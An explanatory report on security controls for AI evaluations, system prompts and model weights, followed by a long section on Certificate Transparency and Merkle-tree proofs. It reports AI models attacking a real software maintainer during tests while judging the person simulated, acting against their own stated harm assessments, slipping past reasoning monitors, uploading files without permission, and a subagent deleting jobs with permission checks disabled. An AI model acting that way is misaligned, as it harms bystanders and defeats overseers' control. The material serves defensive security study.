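During the July test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If that mistake had caused the attack, better information might have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this possibility without any connection to the internet:

1. They took a summary of the model's work up to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. Software produces such summaries during long tasks so that the model can continue without rereading everything.
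2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the responses of websites and other tools.
4. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the test allowed it.

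With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the test's scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample.

An explicit prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 samples. That 12% failure rate is still far too high to rely on the prohibition as a boundary. At that rate, ten runs would have a 72% chance of producing at least one attack. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that testers would normally put such a prohibition in the main instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably.

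The replay really was a simulation, so the model may have been right to doubt the added information. But in July it had made the same judgement about a real person. Its reasons were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

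The problem extended beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that the test might be about alignment, so it is uncertain how it would behave if it did not suspect this.

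These results are strong evidence against using a model's own judgement as a permission boundary. A model can state the right rule and still break it during a long task. If the model wrongly believes that a person is simulated, its restraint and a monitor that reads its reasoning can fail together, because an attack on a simulated person looks harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason.

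UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) similarly concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### Turning off the internet

In its October report, Anthropic said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An earlier cutoff had covered only cybersecurity tests and some others it considered high-risk. The change makes prevention the main safeguard instead of detection, since a model with no outside connection cannot send a false tip like the one discovered 72 days later.

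The suspension will last until Anthropic has established that its security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes part of this monitoring, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

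Anthropic tested its newer blocking measures on the cases in the October report, and the measures stopped every one. This is a weak test because engineers already knew what those cases looked like. Showing that the measures are reliable would take hundreds of representative cases, as it would for an industrial shutdown system.

The suspension also has gaps. It bans internet access during evaluations, but one of the cases involving paid data happened while an Anthropic researcher was using Claude for ordinary work. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its products for customers, so a model tested entirely offline may first have access to the live internet when customers use it.

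Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also turned off live internet access during training, after its agents had uploaded files to public services without permission. One agent uploaded a photograph it had received as part of a task so that it could run an image search. Even after cutting the connection, OpenAI could not be sure of retrieving every copy of the photograph.

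### The cost in realism

Public tests of web search normally use the live internet. A company that replaces it with saved pages cannot directly compare its scores with those of a competitor that still tests live, and the saved pages go out of date. An offline test run by a body like AISI may also underestimate what a real attacker could do. Anthropic dropped some public tests and moved others offline.

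A more difficult problem is that models notice when a test is artificial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that newer models are better at spotting synthetic data and inconsistent tool responses, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may not seem so to the next. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because the model recognised the simulation too often for the findings to be reliable.

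OpenAI found a case where models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An artificial test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them.

Making the change also takes time. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. About two months later, on 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume.

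These drawbacks fall mainly on the organisation that runs the test, whereas the risks of a live test fall partly on people who never agreed to take part, such as the software maintainer. That is a good reason to make isolation the default and to require a specific justification for each exception.

### Opening one connection at a time

Four controls fit these cases, and each leaves something for the others to handle.

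| Control | Example it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connection by default | The false police tip | A wrong configuration, or an unknown flaw in the isolation |
| List of allowed destinations | An attack on an unrelated software project | Harmful messages or uploads to an allowed site |
| Simulated services | A form meant only for practice | A model that recognises the simulation |
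| Named person who can open access | Internet access left on for every run | A careless approval |

The network has to enforce the first control, because the models in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents had been told they were offline when they were not. Before each run, a separate program could try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. This check would catch many configuration mistakes, but not a flaw that only a determined agent would find.

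A list of allowed destinations should distinguish reading from sending. An agent that compares public records may need to open a government website, but it does not need to submit anything there. Even a short list can allow data to leak, as the Claude Cowork leak through Anthropic's own server showed. A list also doesn't help with a test like the one in Philadelphia, where the pages were chosen at random. That test could have used saved copies of the pages, with forms that recorded each submission without sending it.

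Simulated services must also fail closed. If the practice copy of a form does not load, the run should end, and the AI system should not have access to the real form at any point.

Some tests will still need a live connection. Someone other than the researcher who needs the results should open it, just as a clerk should not approve their own payment. An approval might name two websites, allow reading only and expire at the end of the afternoon. The person who opens the connection could also be responsible for contacting a website's owner if something goes wrong, so that the job is already assigned when a problem is discovered.

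SC Media's commentary recommends recording which version ran in every evaluation, how it was configured and who approved it. If an evaluator later finds a faulty configuration, it could look up the runs that used it and warn the affected organisations, without first searching millions of transcripts for signs of an internet connection.

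## Changes to the AI system itself: Grok's prompt and access to model weights

Policy gates and isolated test environments restrict an agent but not the employees who can rewrite its instructions or copy the model, so an AI company also has to divide duties among its own staff.

A system prompt is text the company puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave, usually out of the user's sight. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. A company serves its users from identical copies of the weights, often with the same prompt, so one person's edit to either can change the answers everyone gets. The company can undo a prompt edit in minutes, although it cannot withdraw answers people have already read. It cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level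 3 Protections* (2025) warns that a thief could run the model on outside computers, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards.

### An edit at 3:15 a.m.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions publicly on his social network, X. In May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects. According to xAI's explanation, reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that person had circumvented its existing code review process for prompt changes.

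The company did not name the person or explain how they bypassed the review. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" had done it, but a chatbot's account of events inside its own company is not good evidence. In general, review is easy to bypass if an administrator can accept a change without a second person's approval, or if someone can edit the prompt directly on the live servers.

xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. In February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed through a change without approval. By its own account, then, the company had known since February that one person could change the prompt alone.

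### Three promises and the later record

After the May incident xAI announced three remedies. Only the first is preventive.

| Remedy | Type | Later public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks so that employees cannot change the prompt without review | Preventive | None that outsiders can inspect |
| Publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Detective | Partly kept, with a serious gap in July 2025 |
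| A team monitoring Grok's answers round the clock | Detective | Unclear |

xAI's promise to publish its prompts is the easiest to check. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts. It found no similar disclosure by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. It also found that Anthropic published the prompts for its chat products but not the descriptions of the tools its models can use. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party page, still listed xAI's collection in 2026, though this doesn't prove that the prompts were up to date.

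The published prompts were incomplete in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic replies. xAI blamed the problem partly on a sentence in the system prompt, but Willison found that this sentence was missing from the published history. He attributed the gap to xAI's manual publishing process and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

Evidence about the monitoring team is weaker. In August 2026 users put abusive statements about Musk in their X profiles and got Grok to repeat them in public. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that the replies soon disappeared, though only after screenshots had spread. Someone was evidently watching, but it may not have been that team. The episode is not evidence about prompt review, because the users never changed Grok's prompt.

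### A review that nobody can skip

Jing's executor ran a script only if its hash matched the approved one, and the same method would work for prompts. The servers would load a prompt only if its author and a reviewer had both signed its hash. A prompt edited directly on a server would have no valid signatures, so the server would keep using the previous one. The program that loads the prompt could also publish it, which would close the gap that Willison found.

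Anthropic describes some of these measures for the code that protects its weights. Some changes need additional reviews, each change must carry a cryptographic signature, and designated teams own the critical parts. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, so models' tendency to share blind spots is a concern here too.

A staged release would limit the damage from a bad prompt that passes review. If only 1% of users get the new prompt for the first hour, staff have that hour to catch a harmful sentence before it reaches everyone else. The servers have to enforce the delay, because an employee who skips review would also skip a staged release if it were voluntary.

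Review protects users from changes made by a lone employee but not from instructions that management wants. A commentator quoted by Newsday warned that the people in charge of these systems can easily manipulate the version of the truth the systems give. One of the instructions xAI published told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Publishing the instructions at least lets users see them and decide how far to trust the answers.

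### Two people to open the weights

Few employees need the weights themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) includes a 2024 plan to remove standing access and give researchers tools that work without it. When an employee does need access, the company's two-party control works like maker-checker approval for a payment:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason.
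2. A second person approves or refuses at the time of the request.
3. If the answer is yes, access opens for a limited period and then ends automatically.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The system also rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. A thief with one employee's password would still need that person's key, an approved device, a connection from an approved location and a colleague's consent.

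The colleague may still accept a plausible reason without checking it. It's also unclear from Anthropic's description whether the approver must work in another team. A close teammate can better judge whether the request makes sense, but may find it harder to refuse. A reasonable compromise would be to let a teammate approve access to run a model and require someone from security to approve any copying.

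Malicious insiders are harder to stop. Anthropic's standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a group that includes anyone who can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore does not promise to stop insiders who are authorized to use two-party control. The control may well stop some of them anyway, but Anthropic does not claim that it is enough. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

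The requester and the approver may also feel unable to refuse the CEO. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discusses Anthropic's newer policy, which recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the CEO. Guarding against the CEO would require an approver whom the CEO cannot quickly dismiss or replace.

### A slow way out

A thief who gets past the approvals still has to move the file. Anthropic limits how much data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, which it calls egress bandwidth control. Its weights take up several terabytes, so even a fast connection needs time to carry them. The time is simply

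time = file size ÷ speed of the connection

The table uses illustrative settings, not any company's real ones. It assumes a two-terabyte file, or 16 trillion bits. The last column assumes the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size, which loses some quality.

| Cap on all outgoing data | Full file | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
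| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

A thief could copy the full file over a weekend at 100 megabits a second, but a cap of 10 megabits gives the security team more than two working weeks to notice. Without a cap, the theft would be over in minutes, too soon for detection to help. An incomplete copy is probably of little use because the model needs all its weights to run properly. A thief could use only a tenth of the allowance to avoid attention, but copying the full file would then take about six months.

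The cap has to apply to the total data rate leaving the environment. If each connection has its own limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief who opens a hundred of them can finish copying the weights in under five hours.

Such a low limit need not disrupt text services much, because written answers are small. A 500-word reply takes about 24,000 bits, so 10 megabits a second could carry roughly 400 replies every second. Images and video need far more bandwidth. So does a legitimate transfer of the weights to a new data centre, and staff would have to raise or bypass the cap to make one. Anthropic called its controls preliminary in 2025 and expected to need time to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

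Cloud companies also hold copies of the weights, and a cap on one network does not cover the others. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights can be no safer than the computing providers' security. It adds that the corporate spies Anthropic promises to resist include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access. That should help if a provider is careless, but less if the provider's own administrators steal the weights.

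### When there is no time for a second person

If a chatbot starts posting abuse at 3 a.m., or the approval software breaks, engineers cannot always wait for a colleague to approve a fix. Companies therefore often keep emergency access, called "break-glass" access after the glass cover on a fire alarm. This may be an account with broad permissions whose credentials are kept in a sealed store, or a switch that turns a control off.

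Emergency access is an obvious target because it bypasses the normal control. An attacker can steal the emergency credential, or cause an outage so that its use looks routine. Exceptions also tend to outlast the reason for them. In 2025, Anthropic said it planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" as part of its own security work.

Two later failures at Anthropic show what can happen when a bypass stays in place, though neither involved emergency access. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes both. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting switched off the classifiers that block dangerous biological content for about 50,000 outside workers who gave feedback on the models. It also switched off the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so the company lost both prevention and detection. The workers had about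 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

The gap also made unauthorized access by contractors more serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers.

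In the second case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Following old instructions, the agent launched subagents with permission checks switched off, and one deleted a large number of computing jobs. Monitoring did not cover the subagents, and Anthropic learned of them only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

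An expiry date is a simple remedy. If the classifier exemption had lapsed every 30 days, someone would have had to renew it about ten times and could have asked each time why it was still there.

A company can also let one person make the system safer in an emergency while still requiring two to make it more open:

| Emergency | One person may | Two people must |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot posts harmful replies | Switch it off or restore the last reviewed prompt | Approve a new prompt |
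| Someone may be stealing the weights | Cut the outside connection and end all sessions | Reopen the connection |
| The approval software fails | Keep the current model running | Open the weights, using a credential split between them |

A resentful employee could abuse the access in the middle column to take the service offline. That would be expensive, but the company could restore the service, whereas it could not recover stolen weights. For the rare emergency that needs full access, the credential should expire within hours, and its use should alert people the holder cannot overrule. Someone other than the holder should then review what happened and replace the credential.

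### What outsiders can check

Other developers' published standards include some of the same controls. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the security section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for encryption of unreleased weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions, and restricted outgoing connections. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main security document.

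Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks in April 2026. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

Outsiders can compare these promises and see when a company weakens one, as Anthropic's published policy history shows for its promise about insiders. Certificates under standards such as ISO 27001 show that auditors have examined a company's general security programme, but the public can't learn from them how low the data cap is, how often approvers refuse a request, or how many people can use emergency access.

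Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, including two-party approval and the data cap. The public version withholds caveats about six of them and does not identify the six. This secrecy is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether two-party approval is one of the six.

Selected reviewers can see more. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of an earlier report on sabotage risk. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August. Since April 2026, a separate trust has been able to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick only friendly ones.

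Companies could publish some figures without helping thieves, such as the number of requests for access to weights, the share that approvers refused and the number of times staff used emergency access. A refusal rate of zero over thousands of requests would suggest that the approvers add little. Readers would still have to trust the company's count. Public logs for website certificates were designed to reduce a similar need for trust.

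## Certificate Transparency: how a log can prove it has not been altered

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address.

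Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and any of them can generally issue a certificate for any site. A bank can choose its own authority carefully and still be impersonated because a different one was hacked or careless. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that lets anyone see which certificates the authorities have issued and check that nobody has altered the logs.

### The false certificate for Google

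In 2011 an intruder took over the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports on the security company Fox-IT's investigation. The intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

DigiNotar had a preventive control. Its signing keys were held in a separate device, and staff had to activate a key with a smartcard before it could sign a certificate. But investigators found traces of an automatic process that could run only while a key was active. Staff had apparently left some keys active, so the intruder didn't need a card.

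DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. It missed one for google.com's subdomains, which was discovered only when someone posted it publicly on 28 August. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticised the company for not reporting the attack immediately.

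The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not tell whether there were more. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so the absence of suspicious entries did not rule out other false certificates. Google had no list of its own to check either, because certificate authorities did not have to publish the certificates they issued.

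### From a chain to a tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is the hash chain from the invoice example, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. If rₙ is the latest record and cₙ₋₁ is the previous value of the chain, the new value is

cₙ = hash(cₙ₋₁, hash(rₙ))

The drawback of a chain is that checking it takes a lot of data. To show that one record belongs to the chain, the operator must supply the hash of every later record. In a log of a billion records with 32-byte hashes, the proof for a record in the middle is about 16 gigabytes, which is too much for a browser to download before opening a web page.

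A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains. This last hash is called the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the second version of the Certificate Transparency standard, give an example with seven records. Here h4 is the hash of record 4, and h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together:

| Level | Hashes |
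|---|---|
| Root | hash(h1234, h567) |
| Groups | h1234 = hash(h12, h34) and h567 = hash(h56, h7) |
| Pairs | h12 = hash(h1, h2), h34 = hash(h3, h4) and h56 = hash(h5, h6) |
| Records | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6 and h7 |

Record 7 has no partner, so its hash moves up a level unchanged. (The standard requires one marker in front of each record and a different one in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.) The log's operator signs the root and publishes it with the number of records.

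### Proving that a record is there

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For record 4 it consists of three hashes: h3, h12 and h567. Someone who has the record and the signed root checks it as follows:

1. Hash record 4 to get h4.
2. Hash h3 and h4 together to get h34.
3. Hash h12 and h34 together to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 and h567 together, and compare the result with the signed root.

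Suppose the operator changes one letter of record 4. This changes h4, and therefore h34, h1234 and the root, while h12 and h567 stay the same. The four steps no longer produce the signed root. To keep the old root, the operator would have to find a different record with the same hash, which is infeasible with a modern hash function.

Each extra level doubles the number of records a tree can hold, so the longest proof for n records has log₂ n hashes, rounded up.

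| Records | Hashes in the longest proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, reports the same 448 bytes for a 10,000-entry log of AI agents' actions.

### Proving that nothing has been rewritten

The operator could still alter record 4 and sign a new root that matches. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that a newer log begins with exactly the same records as an older one.

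Suppose a website owner saved the root, h1234, when the log held four records. The log now has seven records, and the operator sends one hash, h567. The owner hashes h1234 and h567 together and compares the result with the new root. If the two match, the first four records are unchanged. If the operator has altered record 4, the new root was built from a different h1234, and the operator cannot feasibly find a value to send that would make the two match.

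The proof is longer when the old records do not form a single complete group. The root of the first three records is hash(h12, h3), and the proof that the seven-record log extends those records contains h3, h4, h12 and h567. The owner rebuilds the old root from h12 and h3, then the new root from all four hashes. Even for a billion records, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

A saved root protects only the records that existed when someone saved it. An owner who has only the three-record root would not notice a later change to record 4, so outsiders have to keep collecting roots as the log grows.

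### What browsers refuse

A certificate usually passes through the system in five steps:

1. The authority sends the planned certificate to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. In the original design, the operator conventionally has 24 hours to do so.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the certificate and issues it.
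4. The visitor's browser checks the timestamps and rejects the certificate if there are too few.
5. The website's owner, or a monitoring service, reads the new log entries and looks for certificates that the owner did not request.

Step 5 is a detective control that works only after the authority has approved the certificate. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not themselves prevent false certificates. Step 4 adds a preventive control. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. The logs must belong to at least two different operators.

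This rule blocks secret certificates, but it doesn't block false ones that have been logged. Had it existed in 2011, Chrome would have rejected the google.com certificate if DigiNotar's intruder had left it out of the logs. If the intruder had logged it, Google could have found it within about a day, instead of seven weeks after the first false certificate. Users could still have had their passwords stolen during that day.

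The check also fails open when a copy of Chrome has gone 70 days without an updated list of approved logs. Chrome then stops requiring timestamps, because it would otherwise reject more and more legitimate websites whose timestamps came from logs missing from its list. As a result, people with the most outdated browsers lose this protection.

### What a dishonest operator can still do

The proofs show that a record is under a particular root and that one root extends another, but not that everyone has received the same root.

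Suppose a log's operator is helping someone impersonate a bank. The operator builds two trees that differ only in record 4. It shows the victims the tree with the false certificate, and shows the bank only the tree with a harmless certificate in that position. Every inclusion and consistency proof is valid within its own tree. Laurie and colleagues concede that because of this attack, called a split view, users of their design have to trust each log.

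An operator can also sign a timestamp for a certificate and never add the certificate to the log. Valsorda explains that browsers would not normally notice, because they check the signed timestamp and not an inclusion proof. Chrome's two-operator rule helps, since one honest operator is enough to make the certificate public. The rule is a form of segregation of duties, and it fails if both operators cooperate with the attacker.

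As with a hash chain, the operator can rewrite the whole log without detection if nobody outside has kept an earlier root. A company that keeps a Merkle tree on its own server and never shares the root therefore gains very little over an ordinary file.

### Witnesses and monitors

All three problems become easier to detect when outsiders compare what they have seen. If an operator has signed two different roots for a log of the same size, the two signatures prove that something is wrong, and anyone can check them.

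A witness is an independent party that does this comparison routinely. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes how one works. The witness stores the last root it signed for each log. When it receives a newer root, it checks the consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. One honest witness can show that a log has only added records, but detecting split views takes several.

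Suppose readers accept a root only if N of M witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need 2N signatures between them. There are only M witnesses, so the number who must have signed both is at least

2N − M

With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 8, one dishonest witness could be enough for a split view. With a threshold of 10, it would take five. The higher threshold also makes the log easier to stop, because readers would have to reject new roots whenever six witnesses were offline, rather than eight.

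The formula treats witnesses as independent. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 purpose-built devices called ArmoredWitnesses, but one team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so trust in all of them depends on that team's reputation. A flaw in their shared software could also make them all fail together. For this purpose, five witnesses from five unrelated organisations might be more useful than fifteen from one.

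Witnesses don't read the records, so they would sign a root that covers a false certificate for a bank. A monitor looks for such certificates by downloading the entries and checking them for names it has been asked to watch. The monitor and the people it protects must also rely on some of the same witnesses, or the log's operator could show each group a different tree.

Chrome does not require witness signatures for certificates. Google instead runs its own monitor, which checks whether logs are available, include the certificates they promised and remain consistent. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the resulting incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). This is reasonable while Google is competent and honest, but it relies heavily on one company, which also makes the browser and runs some of the logs.

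### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that tells millions of devices where to find websites. An impostor at that address could send people to the wrong websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the address without Cloudflare's permission.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports Fina's explanation that staff had entered the wrong address while testing. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. To misuse one, an attacker would also have needed the matching private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not.

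The certificates were in the public logs all along. Cloudflare runs such logs and sells a service that includes alerts about unexpected certificates, yet it missed these certificates for more than 18 months. It wrote that it had "failed three times". Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It had too many certificates to review by hand and had not built good enough filters. It also had not turned on alerts for all its own domains, because they were so noisy.

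Outsiders found the certificates instead. Someone posted about them on a technology forum on 1 September 2025, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports over the next two days. Cloudflare began investigating on 3 September, after Youfu Zhang reported the certificates publicly on a mailing list. Three of them were still valid at that point. Microsoft started blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare got in touch, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

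The response was fast once somebody read the log. Knight Capital's response might also have been fast if anyone had acted on the 97 emails. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Most software that uses its address service does not require proof that a certificate was logged, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked with that software.

In October 2026, Chrome used the logs to respond to an attack. Attackers had hijacked domains under the national endings of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa and obtained certificates for them. Chrome blocked the known certificates, then searched the logs to find and block others belonging to organisations that had not been identified, according to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026). Google advised domain owners to monitor the logs and to publish records naming the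 authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domains. Those records are a useful preventive control against a careless authority, but they are weaker against this attack because someone who controls a domain's address records may be able to remove them.

### One wrong bit

A log can fail without being attacked. On 30 June 2021, the monitor Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, and calculated a root hash that did not match the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. The two versions of the entry's hash that Ayer sent to a mailing list differ by a single bit, which made the first byte 182 instead of 183. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably flipped the bit.

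DigiCert could not repair the log, even though the error was accidental, because the protections against forgery also prevent honest corrections. It would have needed to find a certificate that hashed to the incorrect value in the log, and the system depends on nobody being able to do that. It also could not sign a corrected root, because it had already signed a different root for the same number of entries.

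Chrome stopped relying on the Yeti 2022 log for new certificates on 21 July (O'Brien, 2021, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*). Existing websites kept working because their certificates also carried a timestamp from at least one other log, and Chrome continued to count timestamps that Yeti 2022 had issued before its retirement. A design that cannot tolerate errors needs this kind of redundancy.

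Such failures are not especially rare. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 ended the life of a log:

| Failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Promised certificates never added | 6 |
| Certificates added too late | 5 |
| Outages lasting several days | 5 |
| Conflicting signed roots | 4 |
| Lost data, an altered entry or a stolen key | 3 |

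The list attributes none of them to a dishonest operator. Even the conflicting roots, which look like a split view, came from mistakes. In 2016 an operator reused a live log's key for a test log, and in 2020 another connected a test log to live storage. This is reassuring about operators' honesty so far, but an operator caught with two roots could plausibly blame a similar mistake. Chrome therefore has to retire a faulty log without first settling whether anyone meant harm.

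Ayer's main recommendation is to issue a timestamp only after the certificate is in the tree and the new root is safely stored. An overloaded log would then slow down instead of issuing timestamps for certificates it can't add in time. Ayer estimates that this change, together with simpler storage and protection against configuration mistakes, would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the 23 failures.

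### The logs in 2026

By December 2026, ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* covered 84 active logs and 115 older ones, with 127.4 billion entries for 30.1 billion certificates. Each certificate appears about four times on average, partly because certificate authorities send it to more than one log.

This growth made the original design expensive. Aas (2025) wrote in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the logs of Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, cost nearly $1 million a year in cloud services. Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in 2013, and each section of its logs filled a database of 7 to 10 terabytes. Monitors sometimes overloaded the logs by trying to download everything.

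A newer design, called a static log, stores the entries and hashes in files of 256 items each, which are cheap to copy and serve. Static logs also add a certificate to the tree before returning the timestamp, as Ayer recommends. Feisty Duck, a security publisher, puts the cost of running the first static log at about $10,000 a year. That is low enough for small organisations to take part, though it isn't directly comparable with Let's Encrypt's bill, which covered several logs. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only static logs.

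Most certificate authorities other than Let's Encrypt have been slower to spread their certificates across different logs. The 2026 *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* found that they mostly use logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Sectigo, itself a certificate authority, pairs a Google log with one of its own. This satisfies the two-operator rule, but for those certificates Google's log is the only one the issuer does not control.

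A public log also has to be practical to read. In June 2026, monitors complained that DigiCert's download limit was too low for anyone to copy its old logs between the announcement of their closure and the closure itself. Roos (2026) agreed in *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs* to keep one set online longer and raise the limit. Once a log disappears, nobody can examine its entries unless someone made a copy.

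Publication also has a drawback for website owners, because it makes their host names easy to find. The ctlogs.dev search covers 6.8 billion host names, including those of machines that went offline long ago, and anyone can use it to list a particular company's host names. Such a list may be as useful to an attacker looking for a forgotten test server as it is to the owner.

Logging is gradually becoming part of issuing a certificate. DigiCert was due to begin logging all its public certificates, including test certificates, on 1 June 2026 because of Chrome's rules for certificate authorities. Chrome cannot enforce these rules on authorities it does not trust, which included Fina.

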